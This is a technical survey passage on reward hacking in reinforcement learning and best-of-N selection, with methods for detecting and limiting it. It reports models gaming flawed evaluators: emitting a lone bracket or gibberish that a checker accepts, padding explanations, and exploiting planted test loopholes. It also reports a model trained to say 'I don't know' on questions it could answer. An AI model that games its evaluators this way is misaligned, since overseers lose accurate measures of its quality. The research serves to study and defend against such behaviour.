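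The rate can also rise when the model is not learning to exploit the evaluator. A noisy evaluator credits some criteria by mistake at every check. If these mistakes add 100 credits per check while real gains shrink from 150 to 50, the rate climbs from 40% to 67% even though the number of mistakes stays the same. The number of rejected credits is therefore worth plotting alongside the rate.

In this case, scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also showed harm. The model trained with the weaker evaluator scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger evaluator was still improving at the end of training. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

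The weaker evaluator gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), gave credit for things the answer didn't state (35%), or matched the claim too loosely (29%). These proportions barely changed during training, so a sample of early mistakes is a good guide to later ones.

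Because the panel applies the same criteria as the evaluator, the panel can't find faults in the rubric. After medical training with the stronger evaluator, three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

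Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write that way unprompted. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the evaluator's score peaked at or near the end of training. The signal measures how well the model has learned to follow the rubric, so it presumably wouldn't reveal faults in the rubric either.

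### Accepted answers that are wrong

For evaluators that only pass or fail an answer, a simpler measure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call this the hacked share, q. If the evaluator accepts a fraction p of all answers and never rejects a correct one, the fraction of correct answers is

p(1 − q).

Suppose training raises acceptance from 50% to 90% while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, grows from 20% to 60%. Accepted correct answers then fall from 40% to 36% of all answers, although the reward nearly doubles. Unlike the exploitation rate, q includes every accepted error, even those the model already made before training.

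The hacked share can reinforce itself, because accepted errors earn the same reward as correct answers. The more of them the model writes, the more strongly the updates push towards them. Depending on what the answers have in common, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can also favour accepted errors, even more than correct answers, or make them less likely.

In a small simulated task, the starting value of q determined the shape of the curve. When q started at 10%, correctness kept improving. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

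Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the evaluator checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of training, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had built the loophole and taught the model to use it beforehand, so the result shows how large the gap between score and quality can get but doesn't show how often such a gap occurs.

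### What the training logs can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, the operator could not have noticed this from the logs, even if they were complete. As with the swapped labels earlier, the evaluator would have given the same rewards whichever accepted answers were wrong, so the logs would be identical. Any alarm that relies on them goes off just as often when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong.

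A shift in the answers is evidence of exploitation only when someone knows, from outside the training loop, what a good answer looks like. For example, a reader can see that a lone bracket doesn't solve an equation, even if the evaluator rewards it.

Reference labels supply that knowledge, and even a modest number can help considerably. In the digit task, the researchers checked accepted answers and corrected each update to push the model away from the errors they found. Test accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. Answer keys for a tenth of the prompts had a similar stabilising effect in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment with a panel of evaluators.

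### Does a best-of-N curve predict what training will do?

An accuracy-versus-N curve is much cheaper than a training run, so it would be useful if the curve gave advance warning. In one idealised case, it predicts the result exactly. When training includes a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β).

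If the reward is ln u, where u is the answer's quantile in the evaluator's ranking, and β = 1/(N − 1), then the second factor is u^(N−1), which is how best-of-N weights the same answers. The trained model's average quality would equal V(N), so a penalty of β = 0.1 would correspond to N = 11.

Real training differs from this in two ways that affect exploitation. First, the reward is usually the raw score, which can favour extreme answers far more strongly than the logarithm of a rank does. Second, all answers share one set of weights, so rewarding one answer changes the probability of others, including kinds the original model almost never produced.

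Training also gives rare exploits more chances to appear. An exploit that appears in one of every 10,000 answers would decide only about 2.5% of best-of-256 choices, which is easy to miss. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs averaging about 59,000 answers each. The same exploit would appear about six times in such a run even if its rate stayed constant, and each reward makes it more likely to appear again.

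We found no study that measured a best-of-N curve before training and tested whether it predicted exploitation during training. Such a test would need several evaluators, each with a labelled curve on the untrained model's answers. Researchers would then train against each evaluator with several random seeds and label answers throughout training. They could check whether an early peak in the curve or a negative tail excess is associated with an early fall in quality, and whether it predicts that fall better than the evaluator's ordinary accuracy does.

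Existing comparisons measure the final performance of trained models instead. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores on a new benchmark with their results in best-of-N and in training. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results and were a helpful guide to training, but using the top-scoring reward model didn't ensure a good trained model. Training results could be much worse when the reward model and the model being trained had different origins.

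Ordinary accuracy doesn't look like a good substitute. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it, and concluded that accuracy may not fully reflect over-optimization. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that the top reward models' scores on a popular benchmark correlated negatively with results after training.

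### A better test score and a worse training run

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, show how an evaluator can improve on static tests and still fail in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with answer keys. A rule-based program checked each answer against the key. The answers it accepted were almost always correct, but it also rejected about 14% of correct answers because of differences in format. A language model therefore rechecked every answer the program rejected.

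With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model in this role, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to check answers, which improved its results on static tests. When it was used in training, the reward stayed close to the score from a GPT-4o oracle for about 450 iterations. Then the reward jumped, and the oracle's score later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker could accept as a correct answer. The best checkpoint from this run reached only 55.6% average accuracy.

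The next table adds the results of deliberate attacks, in which the researchers gave each evaluator nonsense answers to 471 problems. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that were accepted.

| Evaluator | Precision, recall | Fooled by empty symbols | Fooled by gibberish | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1.5B model | 0.68, 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
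| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73, 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90, 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

The fine-tuned evaluator's precision and recall made it look more reliable than it was. The attacks helped assess xVerify, which outputs a verdict without writing out its reasoning, but they didn't show which of the other two evaluators would be exploited in training. Gibberish fooled the ordinary evaluator twice as often as the fine-tuned one, but the model in training used it to exploit only the fine-tuned one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak to find the ordinary evaluator's flaws. If so, a stronger model might find them.

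A best-of-N curve would probably have missed this failure too. An untrained maths model rarely answers with a lone bracket, so even a large labelled pool might contain no examples of one.

### Gaps in both directions

A proxy can also understate quality. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute true quality exactly. The model receives a request that a set of access rules has allowed or blocked, and it must name the features that caused the decision, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features mattered. True quality is high when an explanation names those features and few others.

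The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models for 150 steps against evaluators with different flaws. True quality started at 0.73. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Evaluator's flaw | Pairs ranked wrongly before training | True quality after training | Score minus true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 | 0 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 | +0.46, +0.56 |
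| Checks only the stated decision | 50% | 0.71 | +0.23 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 2% to 4% | 0.88, 0.84 | −0.31, −0.38 |
| Uses a language model to read explanations | 9% | 0.87 | +0.04 |

Only the evaluator that ignored irrelevant features was exploited in the usual sense. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. The evaluator that checked only the decision soon gave every answer a full score. GRPO-style training learns from score differences within a group of answers, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. Random misreading weakened the training signal, and the proxy score fell further than true quality did.

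The evaluator with a missing rule gave scores more than 0.3 too low, yet the model trained on these scores did about as well as it did with exact rewards. An operator who trusted the scores would have abandoned a successful run. The training worked because the evaluator nearly always ranked explanations correctly, and this kind of training mostly uses the ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the ranking errors before training, on explanations they had written for this purpose. The share of pairs ranked wrongly is the error rate of best-of-2, so this measurement comes closest to testing whether selection quality predicts exploitation. That error rate predicted which kind of gap would appear when combined with the direction of the evaluator's errors and a short pilot of how often all scores in a group were equal. In the first 13 runs, evaluators that overrated answers did 2.3 times as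 much damage as those that underrated them, for the same amount of ranking error reaching the model.

The researchers repeated the work with different software, models and settings. In all ten new runs, the evaluator that ignored irrelevant features led to lower true quality than exact rewards did. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, down from 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the causes they tested explained the difference. The audit looks useful for ranking evaluators by risk, but it can't predict the size of the loss. It also had an advantage most operators lack, because its test explanations already included examples of padding, the exploit the model later learned.

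### Forecasting when exploitation takes over

An operator who already knows about a loophole still has to work out when the model will start to rely on it. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with planted loopholes, and defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the exploit. A higher rate of exploitation before training didn't necessarily mean an earlier onset, and changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per prompt could shift the onset considerably.

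This seems to conflict with the simulated task above, where the starting share of accepted errors determined the outcome. But that simulation varied only this share, while real training recipes differ in many ways at once.

SimHack predicts the onset by simulating the model's behaviour instead of its weights. For each training problem, it tracks the probability of a correct answer, an exploit or anything else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using patterns learned from earlier runs. It was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and applied to eight unseen training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model.

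| Method | Error in predicted median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Five real runs did worse because the onset varies so much between runs. The simulator also helped find orderings of the same problems that nearly doubled the time before onset. It showed that more answers per prompt made the onset earlier, which is similar to best-of-N. However, SimHack needs earlier runs in which someone could recognise the exploit, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

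Asking the model questions during training may also give a warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against incomplete tests with three known loopholes. In their main run, the pass rate on these tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

At each checkpoint, researchers showed the model a program and asked whether it solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Other language models graded the replies. The grades rose before exploitation became frequent, and predicted its onset and severity better than the current exploitation rate did. A high grade shows that the model understands the loophole, but the model could use that understanding to write sound programs. The grade is therefore a reason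 to look more closely, but it doesn't establish that anything has gone wrong.

### Outliers inside the reward model

Another approach is to look for answers that produce unusual numbers inside a reward model. Miao and colleagues introduced InfoRM, a reward model designed for this, in 2024, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the method. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. It is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest.

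To look for exploitation, the operator first collects these numbers for answers the model wrote before reinforcement learning, and computes their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance of a new answer s from this group is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated numbers usually vary by 1 and by 3, a deviation of 3 gives a distance of 3 in the first but only 1 in the second.

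If the numbers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each answer a p-value. The method flags answers with a p-value below 0.01 and tracks the share it flags. That share should be about 1% for ordinary answers, and a rise during training is the warning sign.

Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers showing exploitation were consistently far from the original group, while other answers from the trained models stayed close to it. GPT-4 identified exploitation using a list of common patterns, so the evidence covers exploits people already knew to look for. Miao and colleagues didn't see the same separation in a standard reward model, so an operator would have to train with InfoRM to use the test.

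Like the penalty on unfamiliar answers, this test can flag a better way of answering and miss an exploit that looks familiar. The numbers also come from the evaluator being exploited, so if InfoRM represents an exploit in the same way as a typical good answer, the distance will be small.

### Loss plateaus and outside evaluation

An operator who periodically tests the model on reference labels can stop training when quality starts to fall. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run after two successive falls in an outside evaluation and keeping the best saved version. It compares this rule with stopping when the training loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimises, levels off.

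| Stopping rule | Exploiting runs it stopped (recall) | Stopped runs that were exploiting (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss plateau | 38.3% | 57.0% |
| Two falls in outside evaluation | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Stop every run at a fixed point | 100% | 57.1% |

The loss plateau was no more precise than stopping every reinforcement learning run regardless.

All of these jobs were simulated in a way that favoured outside evaluation. The researchers generated the curves from formulas in which exploiting runs peaked and then declined, healthy runs kept rising, and the loss levelled off at a similar point in both. Real evaluations are noisier, and real curves often flatten. On a flat curve, chance alone puts three successive results in falling order one time in six. Stopping there loses little, but noise can also produce three falling results on a curve that is still rising slowly, where stopping would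 give up further improvement.

The simulation is more informative about timing. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%, because two falls took too long to appear. Outside evaluation also needs a measure that doesn't share the evaluator's errors. The GPT-4o oracle in the maths study was independent enough to expose the exploit.

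### What the model inherits from its judge

Average quality can look good even when a model stops giving a whole category of answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

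A judge's mistakes about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the model had memorised answers that this judge accepted. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Doubts about a kind of question spread much further. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that a Llama model answered correctly, but one strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former capitals it had previously named correctly, none of them in the training data. It still had the knowledge, since it gave the right capital for 94% of them when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

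To confirm the cause, they copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those twelve by hand. At a more lenient setting, Llama refused 5% of known capitals when it had received credit for all twelve and 90% when it had received credit for none.

The loss didn't show up in accuracy or in the overall rate of "I don't know", because the models refused less often on other topics. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, since the judges were uncertain about the same answers. A best-of-N test could easily miss it too, because the harm came from a threshold that accepted only answers above 98%. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which fell short of the threshold but would beat most wrong answers in a ranking.

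## Running the checks on a deployed system

After a best-of-N service goes live, its prompts, language model and evaluator can all change, so a curve measured before launch may no longer describe it. Labelling a new pool of candidates every month would be expensive. It is cheaper to test only whether a smaller N would give users better answers.

Suppose the service compares 64 candidates per prompt and the operator wants to know whether 16 would be better:

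1. Log every candidate and its score, in the order the model wrote them.
2. Find the answer that N = 16 would have chosen, which is the highest-scoring of the first 16 candidates.
3. Draw a random sample of prompts from each type of task.
4. Where the two chosen answers differ, have people label both without seeing the scores or which search chose which.
5. Average the difference in correctness over all sampled prompts, counting identical choices as zero.
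6. Raise an alarm if N = 64 is worse by more than chance would explain.
7. Change the system, then repeat the comparison on new prompts.

Step 2 works because the candidates are independent draws. In a conversation it works for only one reply at a time, since a different reply might have led the user to write something else next.

### How many prompts to label

The best of 64 candidates is among the first 16 on about a quarter of prompts, and both searches then return the same answer. Labeling those prompts wouldn't help compare the searches, because the difference is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Even when the answers differ, both may be right or both wrong, so only prompts where exactly one is correct help to show which search is better.

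Let D be the share of prompts where exactly one answer is correct, and L the loss in accuracy from the wider search. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − L²) / L².

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses this formula to check whether public rankings of language models rest on enough questions. Suppose N = 16 alone is right on 12.5% of prompts and N = 64 alone is right on 7.5%. Then D is 20%, L is 5 points, and the operator needs about 620 prompts. About 155 need no labels and the other 465 need two each, for a total of 930 labels.

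Testing each search on its own set of prompts would take far more work. With accuracies of 65% and 60%, it would need about 1,470 prompts per search, or 2,940 labels. Separate sets of prompts differ in difficulty by chance, and using the same prompts for both searches removes this noise. In 40 comparisons of real language models, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of prompts needed by a factor of 2.15.

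Smaller losses take many more prompts to detect, about 3,900 for a 2-point loss if D stays at 20%. Related prompts also provide less information than independent ones. With ten prompts per customer and a correlation of 0.1 between the differences for the same customer, the number required rises from 620 to about 1,180. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the gap between two models varied so much by subject that allowing for this variation raised the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621.

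### Checking the results more than once

If an operator repeats a test every week as new labels arrive, the chance of a false alarm grows, because each test is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. A 5% test repeated at ten evenly spaced points gives a false alarm about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests allow any number of looks. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes one that works like a series of bets. Its purpose is to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own instructions, but it also suits the comparison of two search breadths:

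1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Skip prompts where both answers are right or both are wrong.
3. On each remaining prompt, bet a fraction λ of the wealth that N = 16 has the correct answer. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ after a win and by 1 − λ after a loss.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

If N = 64 is no worse than N = 16, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds however often the operator checks the results and whenever they stop. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains that the stake can also change between bets, provided it depends only on past results.

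With λ = 0.25, 63 wins and 37 losses bring the wealth to about 30, enough for an alarm. In the example above, this test would need about 490 labelled prompts on average, and about 700 for an 80% chance of an alarm. The default in *PACE*, λ = 0.5, is too large for such a small loss and would lower the chance of an alarm within 700 prompts to under 60%.

An operator rarely knows the best stake in advance, and hedging over several possible losses takes more data. For a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, Kotawala calculates that continuous monitoring needs 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test.

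The 5% limit applies to a single comparison. An operator who monitors 20 types of task could expect up to one false alarm even if all were healthy. Raising the threshold from 20 to 400 brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to 5%, but it roughly doubles the number of prompts needed to detect a real loss.

A long healthy period also slows the test. If the two searches are equally good, 100 bets at λ = 0.25 typically reduce the wealth to about 0.04, so a later decline takes about twice as long to trigger an alarm. Restarting the test after each model update avoids this, but every restart adds another 5% risk of a false alarm.

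### Combining human labels with judge scores

A language-model judge can score thousands of pairs of answers for the price of a few human labels. Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to correct the judge's average error. For each prompt, take the quality of the answer from N = 64 minus that of the answer from N = 16. The estimated average difference is

λ × (judge's average on unlabelled prompts) + average of (human difference − λ × judge's difference) on labelled prompts.

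Here λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get. Suppose λ = 1 and the judge rates N = 64 higher by 4 points on the unlabelled prompts. On the labelled prompts, the judge rates it higher by 5 points, but people rate it lower by 3. The judge therefore overestimates the difference by 8 points, and subtracting this from 4 gives a corrected estimate of a 4-point loss.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge. A held-out judge that shares the evaluator's errors would therefore make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

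How many labels this saves depends on how well the judge's differences track the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the equivalent number of human labels:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/M)),

where n is the number of labelled prompts, M is the total number of prompts and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. With 10,000 prompts and ρ² = 0.4, about 380 labelled prompts would do the work of 620. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

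Many judges would not reach that level here, because the comparison depends on telling apart two answers to the same prompt. The GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's main test had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, which gives a ρ² of only 0.07. With that judge, the operator would still need about 580 labelled prompts.

The method also requires people to label a random sample of prompts, with both answers to each. Labelling only suspicious-looking prompts would bias the result. Anyone adjusting the judge must use separate data. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per condition. Uncorrected judge scores are risky even when they agree closely with people's labels. In one simulated case, they had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement) but produced false positives about 37% of the time.

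Another common correction estimates how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, then uses those rates to calculate true accuracy from the judge's pass rate. Using the same rates for both searches can give badly wrong results, because a wider search finds more wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers in both searches, but 20% of wrong answers from N = 16 and 40% from N = 64. If true accuracy is 65% at N = 16 and 60% at N = 64, the pass rates are 65.5% and 70%. Correcting both with the rates from N = 16 gives accuracies of 65% and 71%, which shows a 6-point gain when accuracy actually fell by 5 points.

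*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal of this kind in a comparison of two language models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but with one judge and the same error rates assumed for both models, the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model got the direction right but put the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value of 4.8.

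A simpler method may work nearly as well. The operator sorts the prompts into ten groups by the judge's score difference, labels a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that after such grouping, the best additional correction of a standard kind reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5.3%. Using early labels to decide where to collect more sometimes helped, but in one set of tests that used this approach, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

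Most methods of this kind assume that earlier labels don't influence which prompts people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An operator needs a version designed for early stopping or adaptive prompt selection to do either. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that a larger panel of judges uses up more of the labels available for calibrating and validating it.

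### How many alarms are right

If few systems are affected, most alarms can be false even when the check is fairly accurate. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, limiting N clearly helped in 9 of 130 cases, or about 7%. At that rate, about 70 of 1,000 systems would be affected. A check that detects 90% of affected systems but also flags 10% of healthy ones would flag 63 of those 70 and 93 of the other 930. Only 63 of the 156 alarms, or about 40%, would be correct.

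That average hides a large difference between tasks. Eight of the nine cases came from the 26 programming tests, and only one came from the other 104:

| Task | Affected | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 7% | 40% |
| Programming | 31% | 80% |
| Everything else | 1% | 8% |

The same alarm should therefore prompt quicker action on a coding service than on a general-knowledge one. These rates come from one public benchmark with 13 reward models, so live systems may have different rates.

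A second check on fresh prompts removes many of the false alarms. If its errors are independent of the first check's, about 86% of systems flagged twice are affected, though 19% of affected systems won't be flagged both times. A repeat doesn't help when the false alarm comes from a fault in the labels, since the fault would affect both checks.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested best-of-N on a simulated robot. A model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. The evaluator was a physics simulator that predicted the result of each movement and scored it, giving safety and progress equal weight. The robot carried out part of the highest-scoring movement, then the process repeated.

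The 60 test cases combined four kinds of task, five instructions for each and three levels of difficulty. The researchers ran every case ten times at each N and gave the evaluator one of three faults:

- random errors in the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction
- a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands
- a simulated arm that responded too strongly

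The robot moved in an accurate simulator, which also supplied the reference labels. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, such as touching a simulated human hand.

Averaged over the three faults, safe completion rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75, compared with 49.8% at N = 75 with an accurate evaluator. The faults removed nearly half of the possible gain, but search still helped overall. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty evaluators and to 4.5% with the accurate one.

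Some groups of tasks did worse with more search. On the hardest tasks near people, with the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. An operator who looked only at the overall average would have missed this.

But each of those percentages comes from only 50 runs, so the fall is from 41 safe completions to 35. Khattar and colleagues also chose which of the 36 groups (four kinds of task, three levels and three faults) to highlight after seeing the results. If N had no effect in any group, the largest fall would still be roughly 18 points by chance.

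A larger comparison with 18 runs per case supports the decline in this group. Safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, a difference of about twice its standard error. The larger comparison showed a weaker pattern in a second highlighted group, tasks with obstacles.

The first group isn't a clear case of exploitation either, because the evaluator's average score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. This can happen because each movement changes the situation the robot faces next, so the averages at different N cover different situations. The easiest obstacle tasks with errors in object positions are a clearer example. The evaluator's score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score of the same movements fell from 0.023 to 0.022 and the number of runs completed safely fell from 16 of 50 to 10.

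To compare search breadths in the same situations, the researchers reused logs from runs at N = 75, as in step 2 above. They applied a stricter rule to the first N candidates at each decision, discarding movements that the evaluator predicted to be unsafe and choosing the one with the best progress score from the rest. The number of chosen movements that were actually unsafe rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. At N = 5, they excluded 268 decisions from the count because the evaluator predicted that every candidate was unsafe. They excluded none at N = 75, which may explain part of the increase.

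Operators therefore need to split results by type of task, and should fix the groups before anyone sees the labels. An operator who picks the worst group afterwards can use half of the prompts to identify it and the other half to measure its loss. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) used such a split on language model leaderboards. The top model's score on the half used to select it differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.4 points. The same selection effect tends to make the worst group in a safety check look worse than it is.

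### What to do after an alarm

The quickest response is to lower N for the affected type of task. This needs no retraining and saves computing time, and the logs already show what the smaller search would have chosen. If using the evaluator makes selection worse as soon as a second candidate is added, the right value is N = 1. A negative tail excess in the labelled pool also favours a lower N.

Choosing the new N from the same labels that triggered the alarm tends to exaggerate the benefit. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, propose a cautious rule for choosing N. It calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate N's improvement over N = 1, widened to allow for the search over N. It then picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

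The method can also use old logs that contain only one labelled answer per prompt, such as feedback collected before the service adopted best-of-N. It predicts the quality of the answer the evaluator would choose at each N, then corrects the prediction with the labelled answers, giving more weight to those the evaluator ranks highly. At large N, few labelled answers rank high enough to matter. If the predictions were no help, 620 labels would be worth only about 19 at N = 64. Such logs are therefore more useful for testing small searches.

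A second response is softer selection, such as soft best-of-N, which HedgeTune can tune on a labelled pool. A third is to recalibrate the evaluator so that it ranks the candidates differently, since rescaling the scores without changing their order would have no effect. Khattar and colleagues did this by changing the relative weights of safety and progress.

They tried both responses at N = 75. Each cell gives safe completions, then runs with a violation:

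| Evaluator's fault | Top score | Soft selection, best setting | Soft selection, original weights | Soft selection, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 45.5%, 8.5% | 47.7%, 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 54.2%, 3.2% | 48.8%, 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 52.3%, 5.4% | 53.9%, 4.4% |

The last two columns test the new weights. For the two arm faults, they leave out the three cases used to fit those weights.

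Soft selection helped somewhat with every fault, but the table shows the best of four settings, chosen on the same runs. The gains of just over 4 points are about 1.5 times their standard error. With the weak arm, soft selection beat the accurate evaluator's 49.8%. This may be luck, or always taking the top score may be a poor rule even with an accurate simulator.

The new weights had mixed effects. In the highlighted group near people, they raised safe completions at N = 75 from 34 of 50 to 43 of 50. Over all the held-out cases with the same fault, the gain was only 1.6 points. The new weights made results worse for the weak arm. For errors in object positions, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero, and violations rose along with safe completions.

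Lowering N is the safest first step because the operator can check its effect in the logs. Softer selection and recalibration need their own tests on new prompts before either is used in place of a lower N. None of these responses repairs the flaw in the evaluator, which could cause harm again if someone later raises N.

### Early alarms and late ones

If the service already returns answers from N = 64, every loss in the labelled sample has reached a user. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a day, searching at N = 64 instead of N = 16 lowers accuracy by 5 points, and people label 50 prompts a day. The sequential test with λ = 0.25 would take about ten days on average to raise an alarm. By then, users would have received about 5,000 more wrong answers than with N = 16.

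The check gives early warning only if it runs on a wider search than users receive. Before moving from N = 16 to N = 64, the operator can keep serving answers from N = 16 and generate 48 extra candidates for a random sample of prompts. For 620 prompts, that means about 30,000 extra answers, and none of the additional mistakes reaches a user. For a robot working near people, where one violation could cause an injury, the operator should run the comparison in an accurate simulator before the wider search controls a real arm.

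Testing well beyond the planned N can also reveal rare flaws. If one candidate in 10,000 is a trick answer that always wins, it will be selected for about 0.6% of prompts at N = 64, too few to detect a loss with 620 labelled prompts, but for about 10% at N = 1,024. A wide test before each update could expose the flaw while it is still rare in the live service.
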